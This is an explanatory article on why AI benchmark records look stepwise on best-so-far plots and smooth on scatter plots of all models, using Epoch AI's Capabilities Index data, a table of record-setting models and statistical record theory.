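# Best-so-far records and scatter plots of all models: why AI benchmark progress can look stepwise or smooth

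## Three ways to plot the same benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and plots of benchmark scores over time are among the main evidence on how fast AI improves. The same scores can look stepwise or smooth depending on how they are plotted. A plot of only the best score so far looks like a staircase, staying flat for weeks or months and then jumping. Plotting every model instead gives a cloud of points that drifts upward without obvious jumps. A third common chart draws a straight line through the models that set a new best, which also makes progress look smooth.

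### Scores, dates and "state of the art"

Each point on these plots has a score and a date. On a single benchmark, the score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. The date is the model's release date, the day a lab made it available to people outside the lab. This date can be ambiguous, because labs often release a preview first and later update a model under the same name. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, has listed two release dates for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data for its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists 9 April 2025, while its data of 1 September 2026 lists 31 March 2025.

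A "state of the art" claim means that a model has the best score so far on some test. Labs make these claims at launch, about tests they choose themselves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both statements can be true because they are based on different sets of tests.

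A record here is a model that scored higher than every earlier release on one stated measure. Epoch calls this "SOTA on release" and applies the label in hindsight. It estimates all the scores together from its current data, so a test result from 2026 can slightly change the score of a model from 2023. If a lab released two models on the same day and both beat the old best, only the higher-scoring one counts as a record. This happened five times in Epoch's data. GPT-5.4, for example, beat every earlier model but doesn't count, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out the same day with a higher score.

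### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor long-run record of progress. Weak and very weak models both score about 0%, and strong and very strong models both score about 100%. As Epoch AI points out, a benchmark can distinguish only the models in between, and models improve too quickly to stay in that range for long.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a way round this. It combines 59 benchmarks into one scale and now covers 264 models. The benchmarks include chess puzzles, research-level mathematics, repairs to real software and older tests of general knowledge. The statistical model behind the index gives each AI model one number for capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, with *c* for the model's capability, *d* for the benchmark's difficulty and *k* for its slope,

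expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score one half. With a larger slope *k*, scores climb from near zero to near one over a narrower range of capability. Since many models have scores on several of the same tests, Epoch can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in one fit, and can compare two models that have no test in common.

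Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero, and it also adjusts the top of the scale where it knows some questions are faulty. It drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. If a model was tested with different settings, such as how long it may think before answering, Epoch keeps the highest score on each benchmark. Each point in the scatter plot therefore partly reflects a selection of the best results, even before anyone draws a frontier.

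The fit produces capabilities in arbitrary units. Epoch AI converts them with a linear map that puts two models at fixed values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*c* − *c* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (*c* of GPT-5 − *c* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The scale therefore sets the distance between the best model of June 2024 and the best model of August 2025 at 20 points. It has no maximum, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with another. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory, but warns that values may shift slightly as new data come in. Between the two datasets already mentioned, o3-pro fell from 148.75 to 147.51, while its predecessor o3 rose from 146.76 to 147.06. The gap between them shrank from 1.99 points to 0.45, although neither model had changed.

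Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves the same records on the same dates, with the same flat stretches between them, but it can change the heights of the steps. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.2 per point. A rise in ECI from 130.00 to 136.64 lifts the expected score from 12% to 34%, while a rise from 158.55 to 161.71 lifts it from 97.6% to 98.7%. The first step is about twice as large as the second on the ECI, but about twenty times as large on the benchmark.

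Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. The two measures are not independent, because the ECI now includes METR's results among its benchmarks.

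### Eighteen records

The running example uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, which cover about 230 models released from February 2023 to August 2026. Eighteen of them set records. The last two columns are calculated from the dates and scores by subtraction.

| Record | Lab | Release date | ECI | Step | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – |
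| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
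| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
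| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

Epoch's own list is longer, with 23 models, because it keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. Five of the 23 drop out when a single record covers all models. The last of these is GPT-4.5, which scored 137.63 and was the best non-reasoning model when it was released in February 2025. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.67 more than two months earlier.

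The first model in any dataset is a record by default. Epoch's data begin in 2023, so strictly the first record is LLaMA-65B, which Meta released on 24 February 2023 and which scored 109.71. GPT-4 followed 18 days later. It would be a step of 16.48 points above LLaMA-65B, by far the tallest on the chart, but most of that gap would be due to the lack of models from 2022. In Epoch's earlier dataset, which goes further back, GPT-4 is only 7.18 points above GPT-3.5. Epoch starts its own trend at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first true frontier model in the data, and the table does the same.

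The record has risen since the September data. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in the September data, another small shift of the kind Epoch warns about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index. The example uses only the September data because mixing scores from different fits could create steps that no single fit contains.

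### The three plots

Write *t* for a date, and give each model *i* a release date *tᵢ* and a score *sᵢ*.

The pooled scatter has one dot at (*tᵢ*, *sᵢ*) for every model, whether or not it set a record. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also released two smaller versions, so the scatter gained dots at 150.00, 145.91 and 141.11 on one day. It gained more than fifty dots between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with scores from 54.33 to 125.98. No line connects the dots, so readers have to judge the trend themselves.

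The frontier is the running maximum, the highest score that any model released up to a given date has reached:

*F*(*t*) = the largest *sᵢ* among all models with *tᵢ* ≤ *t*

The best-so-far line, or frontier, can rise or stay flat but never fall. Drawn accurately, it has only horizontal and vertical segments. Each horizontal segment is a plateau, the time between one record and the next, and each vertical segment is a step. The fifty-odd models between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set no records, so removing them from the data would not change the line.

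The record-only line uses the same 18 points without the staircase. The simplest version joins each record to the next with a sloping segment, as most charting software does by default. This hides the plateaus and puts the line too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024 with a score of 130.00, and o1-mini came out on 12 September with 136.64. Halfway between those dates, on 1 August, the line is at 133.32, but no model available that day had scored above 130.00. Over the whole example, the segments are about one point above the frontier on average, and the excess is largest where a big increase follows a long gap between records.

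The other version is a straight line fitted to the records alone, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to them. Epoch's chart has two such lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A fitted line need not pass through any of the records, and it rises at the same rate every day, whether or not a new model came out.

It also leaves out a plateau that has not ended yet. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.48 on 9 June 2026, and labs released another 20 models in the dataset by 13 August without beating it. The fit is the same as if the data had stopped on 9 June. Extended to 13 August, Epoch's line for reasoning models reaches 164.48, two points above the best model then available. The frontier is still flat at 162.48 on that date, and the scatter has 20 new dots below it.

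### What the staircase leaves open

The frontier in the table rises 36.29 points in a little over three years, but very unevenly. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, and no later model in the table kept it for more than 104 days before losing it. Two steps in late 2024, o1-mini and o1, make up about a third of the rise. Four other steps add less than a point each.

A running maximum can only stay flat or jump, so it looks like a staircase even when labs improve their models steadily. The dates in the table are release dates, which the labs choose, and the first step depends on where the data begin. The long plateau might be a stall and the two tall steps might be breakthroughs, but these features could also come from the way the record is kept.

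## Why a record of best scores always moves in steps

The frontier can rise only on a day when a lab releases a model, however smoothly the underlying technology improves. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by exactly one point a month, and the lab releases its current version every three months. The frontier then jumps three points at each release and stays flat in between.

Only the number, height and spacing of the steps could distinguish smooth from uneven progress. Mathematicians have studied these quantities for decades in record theory, mostly to understand sports records and record temperatures. The theory starts with the case where there is no progress.

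### Records without progress

Imagine *n* models whose scores are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, so that later models are no better on average than earlier ones. Each of the *n* models is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the latest one is the best, and so sets a record, is

*P*ₙ = 1/*n*

Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) call this the stick-shuffling argument in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*. If someone shuffles *n* sticks of different lengths, the last stick is the longest with probability 1/*n*. This holds for any distribution, as long as exact ties cannot occur.

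Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577

The expected number of records is 2.9 in ten releases, 5.2 in a hundred and 7.5 in a thousand. Each further record tends to take far longer than the one before. A record set at release *n* lasts through the next *k* releases with probability *n*/(*n* + *k*), which is the chance that the best of the first *n* + *k* models is among the first *n*. A record set at the tenth release therefore has an even chance of lasting through the twentieth, and one set at the hundredth has the same chance of lasting through the two-hundredth. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) notes that very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite.

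Each new record typically takes longer to beat than the last, as Erdil and Sevilla (2023) explain in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. If the current record is in the top 10% of the distribution, beating it takes about ten more tries. The new record will then typically be in the top 5%, and beating that takes about twenty. They prove that in the long run the waits grow by a factor of about *e*, or 2.7, from one record to the next.

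AI benchmark records come more often than they would without progress. With no progress, the roughly 230 models in Epoch AI's data should have set about six records, give or take two, but they set 18. The mismatch is proportionally larger for recent models. About half of the models came out after the end of 2024, and without progress they should have added an average of 0.7 records, but they added 11. Erdil and Sevilla saw the same mismatch on older machine learning benchmarks, where the waits between records were constant or grew slowly.

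A growing number of attempts could also keep producing new records. *Records in a changing world* (Krug, 2007) describes a model of this kind that Yang proposed for Olympic records. If the number of athletes grows by a factor *a* between one Games and the next, the chance of a new record settles at 1 − 1/*a*, even if athletes never improve. Yang put the growth factor at about 1.08, which gives a 7% chance per Games. That was too low to explain how often athletes broke records, so Ballerini and Resnick turned to a model in which the athletes improve.

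Erdil and Sevilla object more broadly to explaining benchmark records by more attempts alone. If you can freely choose both the distribution of scores and the rate of attempts, you can fit any rising series, so a good fit explains little.

### A steady trend plus noise

Ballerini and Resnick's model is now known as the linear drift model. The score of the *n*th release is

*X*ₙ = *Y*ₙ + *cn*

where *c* is the average gain per release and *Y*ₙ is random noise. "Noise" here covers everything that puts a model above or below the trend, including its size, its training budget and luck in testing. Each release gets a fresh draw from the same noise distribution. The trend itself is perfectly straight, so any unevenness in the frontier comes from the noise and from the rule of keeping only the maximum.

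To set a record, a new release has to beat every earlier model. When scores trend upward, only a limited number of recent models have a real chance of scoring higher than the new one. The trend has risen by 50*c* since the model from 50 releases ago, for example, so that model rarely scores higher. Because the number of such recent models stops growing, the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. Ballerini and Resnick proved this for any noise distribution with a finite mean.

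For most distributions nobody has an exact formula for that constant. The Gumbel distribution is an exception. It has a single peak and a longer tail above it than below. Its cumulative distribution, the chance that the noise is below *y*, is

*G*(*y*) = exp(−e^(−*y*/*b*))

where the scale *b* sets the width. The standard deviation is about 1.28*b*. The maximum of many independent draws often follows this distribution closely, so it is a reasonable choice if labs release the best of many internal candidates.

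If the latest release has noise *y*, it beats the model from *i* releases earlier when that model's noise was below *y* + *ci*. For the Gumbel distribution, the chance of this is *G*(*y*) raised to the power α^*i*, where α = e^(−*c*/*b*).

The latest release must beat all *n* − 1 earlier ones. Multiplying the chances adds their exponents, so the product is *G*(*y*)^*S*, where *S* = α + α² + … + α^(*n*−1).

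The last step is to average over all possible values of *y*. Whatever the noise distribution, *G*(*y*) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of *u*^*S* over that range is 1/(1 + *S*). So

*P*ₙ = 1/(1 + α + α² + … + α^(*n*−1)) = (1 − α)/(1 − α^*n*)

With no trend, α is 1 and the formula returns to 1/*n*. With any upward trend, α^*n* shrinks to nothing as releases accumulate, which leaves

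*P* = 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*)

*P* depends only on the ratio *c*/*b*, and is close to that ratio when the trend is slow. Wergen derives the same approximation for exponentially distributed noise, so the noise doesn't have to be exactly Gumbel. Extreme values must still be rare, though. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) show in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* that if the noise has such a heavy upper tail that its mean is infinite, the record rate falls to zero however fast the trend rises.

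### How tall the steps are

The average height of a step follows from simple bookkeeping. Over a long period the frontier must rise by *c* per release on average. If it rose more slowly, the ordinary models would overtake it, which is impossible for a maximum. If it rose faster, it would pull ever further ahead of the models that set it. Only a share *P* of releases raise the frontier at all, so those releases have to supply the whole rise:

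mean step = *c*/*P*

Gouet and colleagues' results allow an exact check. They derive the chance that a release beats the old best by more than some margin δ, which for Gumbel noise of scale *b* comes to

1 / (1 + e^(δ/*b*) × α/(1 − α))

Integrating this over all margins from zero upwards gives the average rise per release, and the answer is exactly *c*.

If the trend is slow, with *c* = 0.1*b*, the average gain per release is small compared with the scatter among models. *P* is then 0.095, so a record occurs about every 10.5 releases, and the mean step is 0.1*b*/0.095, or 1.05*b*. If the trend is fast, with *c* = 2*b*, *P* rises to 0.86, so most releases set a record, and the mean step is 2.3*b*.

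| Gain per release, *c* | Record rate, *P* | Releases per record | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05*b* | 0.05 | 20.5 | 1.03*b* |
| 0.1*b* | 0.10 | 10.5 | 1.05*b* |
| 0.5*b* | 0.39 | 2.5 | 1.27*b* |
| 1*b* | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.58*b* |
| 2*b* | 0.86 | 1.2 | 2.31*b* |
| 4*b* | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.07*b* |

Progress is twice as fast in the second row of the table as in the first. The steps are almost the same height, but records come twice as often. When the trend is slow, the scatter among models determines the height of the steps, and the speed of progress affects how often they occur. At the bottom of the table, nearly every release is a record, so progress determines the height of the steps, and the mean step is close to the gain per release.

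Slower trends also produce more uneven steps. With *c* = 0.1*b*, half of all steps are below 0.74*b*, but about one in 21 is more than three times the average. With *c* = 2*b*, only about one in 140 is more than three times the average for that trend. A long plateau followed by a tall step is therefore normal when progress is slow, even if it is perfectly steady.

A rough fit puts Epoch's data near the slow end. Of the 225 releases after GPT-4, 17 set records, so *P* is about 0.076. The frontier rose by 36.29 points, or 0.16 per release and 2.1 per step. The formula for *P* then gives a noise scale *b* of about 2.0 points. With these values, the model predicts that about 11 of the 17 steps will be larger than one point, four larger than three points and one larger than six. The actual numbers are 13, three and two.

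The fit is also consistent with the year-long plateau after GPT-4, though less clearly. GPT-4's record lasted through 54 releases. A given plateau would last that long only 1.4% of the time, but the chance of at least one such plateau among 17 is about 20%. The calculation shows that a steady trend can produce a mixture of steps much like the real one, but it can't show that progress was steady, because its values come from the same frontier it describes.

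### Releases are not independent draws

The weakest assumption in the drift model is that every release gets independent noise. A lab can compare a new flagship with its last one before launch and hold the new one back if it is worse. In Epoch AI's data, flagships usually score higher than their predecessors. Scores rose with every new release across the eight models in Anthropic's Opus line, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 5, and across Z.ai's five GLM models, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2.

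Some new models score lower than earlier ones from the same developer. Claude 2.1 scored 1.2 points below Claude 2, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 2.9 points below Grok 4.20, and GPT-4.5 scored 5.0 points below the reasoning model o1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.7 points below GPT-5.5 Pro but 2.4 points above the standard GPT-5.5, so whether it was a decline depends on which of the two it replaced.

These runs of improvement are weaker evidence against independence than they look. Successive Opus models gained five points on average, which is large compared with a noise scale of two. Even if the noise were independent, all seven gains would occur slightly more than half the time, according to Franke and colleagues' formula for an unbroken run.

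Distance from the frontier is more informative. Lines of models tend to keep their places relative to the frontier, whereas independent noise would put a line near the top on one release and far below it on the next. Every Opus model was within about four points of the frontier on its release date. Mistral Medium 3 was 12 points below the frontier at release, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 below. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set all 18 records, although other developers made more than half of the models. If all the models' scores had been drawn from the same distribution, we would expect those other developers to have set about ten of the records.

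So many releases had no realistic chance of setting a record. Of the 54 models that came out while GPT-4 held its first long lead, 43 scored more than ten points below it. The calculation that treated each of them as a serious challenger made the plateau look more surprising than it was.

The estimate of the noise scale hardly depends on how many of these releases that set no record it includes. Counting only releases from the three record-setting labs raises both the gain per release and the record rate, so *b* falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 points. The mean step doesn't change, since it is the total rise divided by the number of steps.

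The spacing of records is more sensitive to the distribution of the noise. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, studied whether one record makes another more likely immediately afterwards. They found no effect with Gumbel noise. A record makes the next one less likely with normally distributed noise and more likely with some heavy-tailed distributions.

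The effect is much stronger if each release builds on the last. In a symmetric random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down. Right after a record, the next value is a record half the time, because any increase sets a new one. If we don't know whether the previous value was a record, the chance that the *N*th value is one is about 1/√(π*N*), or 6% for the hundredth. Records therefore come in clusters separated by long gaps, even though the walk has no phases of fast and slow progress.

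A lab's own sequence of flagships combines features of both models. Each flagship inherits much of its predecessor's ability, and the sequence also trends upward. If a lab never releases a flagship worse than the last, every flagship sets a record in that lab's series, and each step is the gain over the previous flagship. The rule that scatter sets the height of steps applies much less to such a lab's series than to the industry's pooled releases.

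### Ties and coarse scores

Two models often get exactly the same score on a single benchmark, although the theory so far assumes they never do. A test with 50 questions and one attempt at each allows only 51 possible scores, two percentage points apart. Two models that each answer 41 questions correctly both get 82%, even if one is slightly more capable.

Whether matching the best score counts as a record depends on the definition. In record theory, a strong record beats the old best, and a weak record beats or equals it. The frontier moves only with strong records. The distinction matters most at the top of a scale. Once a model has scored 100% on a benchmark, no strong record is possible, but every later model with a perfect score sets a weak record, and a launch announcement could call it "state of the art".

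Coarse scoring can also hide new records when scores are well below the ceiling. Suppose successive models would score 80.0%, 80.5%, 81.0%, 81.5% and 82.0% on a fine scale, but a coarse scale rounds each score down to a multiple of two points. The first four models all show as 80% and the fifth as 82%, so the record rises in one two-point step instead of four half-point steps.

Wergen gives a formula for how many strong records rounding leaves. With exponentially distributed noise of scale *b*, no progress and a long series, rounding to multiples of Δ keeps this share of them:

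(1 − e^(−Δ/*b*)) / (Δ/*b*)

Rounding preserves 79% of the records if the rounding unit is half the noise scale, 63% if it equals the noise scale, and 43% if it is twice the noise scale. Wergen and his co-authors encountered this problem in data from American weather stations, which recorded temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rounding changed the number of record temperatures enough that it could in principle hide an effect of global warming.

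Even the ECI, which Epoch calculates to two decimal places, would have fewer records if it were rounded to whole points. GPT-5 Pro would tie with GPT-5 at 150, and Claude Fable 5 would tie with GPT-5.5 Pro at 162, leaving 16 of the 18 records in the table. Claude 3 Opus would keep its record, but its step would grow from 0.32 points to a full point.

Scores can also differ by too little to separate the models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the best model with the fifth best on each of 60 language benchmarks. They judged the gap between the two scores against its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance given the size of the test. On 29 benchmarks, the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors, which counts as high or very high saturation on their index. Benchmarks with more questions tended to have lower saturation.

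The figure of 29 depends on a cautious choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who used the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results. A 400-question test counts as if it had 20 questions. If the top models score around 90% on it, a gap of up to 5.7 points between first and fifth place gives a high rating. Using all 400 questions would lower that limit to 1.3 points. When they tried the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept a similar ranking, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five.

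### Step sizes on older benchmarks

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly tracked AI records one benchmark at a time, and the website Papers with Code collected the results. Erdil and Sevilla used its data up to November 2021 to study how the size of improvements changes as records accumulate. Their dataset had 1,552 improvements to the best score across 435 benchmarks, with no more than 13 on any one benchmark.

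They measured each improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, an increase from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41, and so is one from 90% to 93.1%. This prevents steps from looking smaller just because scores are near 100%. It also makes their results comparable with the ECI, which uses an S-shaped curve where equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds on any one benchmark.

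In Erdil and Sevilla's fitted model, improvements shrink, with the typical size of the *t*th improvement proportional to *t*^(−0.57). The fourth improvement is about 45% as large as the first, and the tenth about 27%. They tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The typical error, a root-mean-square-style average, was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the evidence that improvements shrink is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

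The simplest drift model doesn't predict this, because its average step stays constant. Shrinking steps without much longer waits mean that the frontier was slowing down on those benchmarks, even on the log-odds scale. Steps on the ECI frontier don't clearly shrink. The median is 1.6 points for the first eight steps and 2.0 for the last nine. One difference is that a single benchmark has a fixed set of questions, while the ECI draws on many benchmarks.

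Individual improvements varied widely around the shrinking trend. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones should occur about once in 50 improvements. They checked this against the model's errors and found that about 2% of its predictions were off by a factor of about 7.4. In the drift model with *c* = 0.1*b*, only about 0.5% of steps are more than 7.4 times the median. Very large jumps were thus several times more common on these benchmarks than they would be under a steady trend with Gumbel noise. Real breakthroughs could explain the difference, but so could heavier-tailed noise or gaps in the collected records.

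Erdil and Sevilla had better data on speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories with at least 50 records each. Improvements in speedrunning shrank faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. A few categories also had a clear break, where slow progress suddenly became fast, but none appeared to have two. *On the Records* (2017), a wider comparison by the Santa Fe Institute Postdocs, found that technological records improve much faster than those in sports and games and tend to accelerate. Records in many technological and biological processes also came at steadier rates than those in sports and games.

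The shapes of whole record curves were the subject of Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They also used Papers with Code, and took 1,079 record curves from 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Each curve had at least five results spread over at least a year. After stretching all the curves to the same height and length, they used a clustering algorithm to sort them by shape. It produced three groups:

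- 460 curves rose fairly continuously.
- 378 rose early and then flattened out.
- 241 stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on individual benchmarks is hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. The last group, more than a fifth of the curves, is the best evidence for that. But a curve with five results has only four steps, and stretching it to full height makes its tallest step look large even if the gain was small. In some curves, that step will fall near the end just by chance.

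The flat curves are also ambiguous. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes: the technology stalled, researchers lost interest, or the benchmark reached its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues later tried to distinguish a ceiling from a stall by requiring that scores be near the highest level the benchmark allows. They usually had no independent estimate of that level, so they used the best score so far instead. They acknowledge that ceilings and stalls are often hard to tell apart.

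Missing results may have exaggerated both the plateaus and the bursts. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of research papers and estimated that Papers with Code had included only about a third of the papers that reported a new best score. When a database misses a record, the plateau before it lasts until the next record the database includes, and the two steps merge into one. Suppose the best score rose from 70% to 72%, 74% and 76% at six-month intervals. If the database has only the first and last results, its curve stays flat for 18 months and then jumps six points.

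## Why a scatter of all models looks smooth

A scatter of all models includes every record, so it contains every step of the frontier, but the steps are hard to see. Models released at the same time have very different scores. Other developers' models soon fill the space below each new record, and the dataset mixes large models with small ones. Analysts also often draw a smooth curve through the points. The smoothness is partly an illusion, because the quarterly median scores of the same models are more uneven than the frontier.

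### Vertical spread

The largest step in the example came in September 2024, when o1-mini raised the frontier by 6.6 points. In Epoch AI's table, the models released that month range from 87.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a small programming model from Alibaba, to 136.6 for o1-mini. That 49-point range is larger than the frontier's rise of 36.3 points from March 2023 to June 2026.

However, the date of that lowest model is wrong. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says it released four of the six Qwen2.5-Coder sizes after the other two, and Epoch AI's separate data on open models lists two of those four under November 2024. With all four moved to November, the September models range from 102.4 to 136.6. That spread of 34.3 points is still almost as much as the frontier gained in over three years.

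A scatter also covers a wider range of scores, so each step looks smaller. The frontier chart covers 36 points, and the o1-mini step takes up 18% of its height. The scatter covers 108 points, so the same step takes up only 6%. The plateaus vanish too, because a new dot appears every five or six days on average, whether or not the frontier moves.

Release date accounts for only part of the differences between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used factor analysis to reduce the benchmark scores of 96 model configurations to a few factors. An S-shaped curve over time explained about half of the variation in the main factor. The rest is mostly differences between models of similar age, which appear as vertical spread in a scatter plot.

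People are poor at seeing small jumps against this much spread. Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (*Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2021) showed economists graphs based on data from 11 published papers and asked whether each had a jump at a marked point. The economists missed 54% of the jumps that were about a third of the standard deviation of the noise, and reported a jump in 8% of the graphs that had none.

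In the third quarter of 2024, the standard deviation of ECI scores was 9.3 points, so a jump of that relative size would be about three points. Only three steps on the frontier are larger. A jump is also harder to see in the scatter than in the experiment. Korting and colleagues plotted averages, and every point after the jump moved by the same amount, but a step on the frontier may move only one dot.

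### Followers

o1-mini raised the frontier from 130.0 to 136.6, and no earlier model had scored between those values. By the end of 2024 the scatter had eight other models in that range, and by the end of March 2025 it had thirteen. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model from another developer to beat o1-mini, scoring 139.7 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini's release. By then OpenAI had raised the frontier to 142.7 with o1.

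These followers did not all copy the leader. Epoch classes Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.7 twelve days after o1-mini's release, as a non-reasoning model. How a model reached its score doesn't affect the look of the chart.

The typical score of new models can rise while the frontier is flat. During GPT-4's year-long plateau, the median score of new releases rose from 94.3 in the second quarter of 2023 to 107.4 in the fourth, because other developers were still catching up with GPT-4.

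Several estimates exist of how long catching up takes:

- Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, Epoch AI found, with a range of four to 14 months.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in score was 8 points.

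The second estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older record if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's own estimate has to be higher, the delay rises to six months. Epoch warns that even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

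Such delays turn a step into a ramp. Suppose each follower reaches a new level after a delay *L* that differs from one developer to the next. A step of height *h* then adds this much to the average follower's score after a time *t*:

*h* × the share of followers with *L* ≤ *t*

If the delays were spread evenly between 4 and 14 months, a step of 6.6 points would add nothing for four months and then 0.66 points a month for ten months. After the GPT-4 plateau, new records came every 52 days on average, so about six of these gradual increases would overlap at any time. Their sum would rise fairly steadily, even though each began as a jump.

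### Large and small models

Developers often release one design in several sizes. The six Qwen2.5-Coder models range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Qwen reports that the larger ones perform better, and the ECI agrees:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 87.3 | 102.4 | 107.2 | 112.7 | 116.1 | 119.2 |

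The family's scores span 32 points, or about five points per doubling in size. All six models appear on the scatter, and none is near the frontier.

An average over all models therefore depends on how many small ones are in the data. Suppose a lab releases a large model that scores 150 and a small one that scores 130 in one quarter, for an average of 140. If it releases one large model and two small ones with the same scores the next quarter, that quarter's average is only 136.7, although no model is worse than before.

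The share of small models in Epoch's data has fallen. Half of the 50 models from 2023 have names that give a size of 14 billion parameters or less, but no model from 2025 or 2026 does. Developers still release small models, but few of them get into the index. For example, Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes, and the table includes only the largest. Epoch AI says it prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The bottom of the scatter therefore rises partly because the weakest models of recent years are missing.

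### The fitted curve

A curve drawn through the points is smooth because the analyst chose a smooth formula. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) plotted all models as faint markers and the running maximum as bold ones, then fitted three types of curve to the maximum on each of five benchmarks: a straight line, a symmetric S-curve (the logistic), and an asymmetric S-curve (the Gompertz).

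Krakauer chose between the three formulas using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and a difference of less than about two is usually considered weak evidence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the frontier had only seven points, and the values were 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the straight line. These values are too close to strongly favour any of the three, even though the logistic curve levels off at 94% and the straight line never does. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the selected curve levels off at 104%, a score no model can reach. None of the three formulas can produce a step, so the fit could not have shown one.

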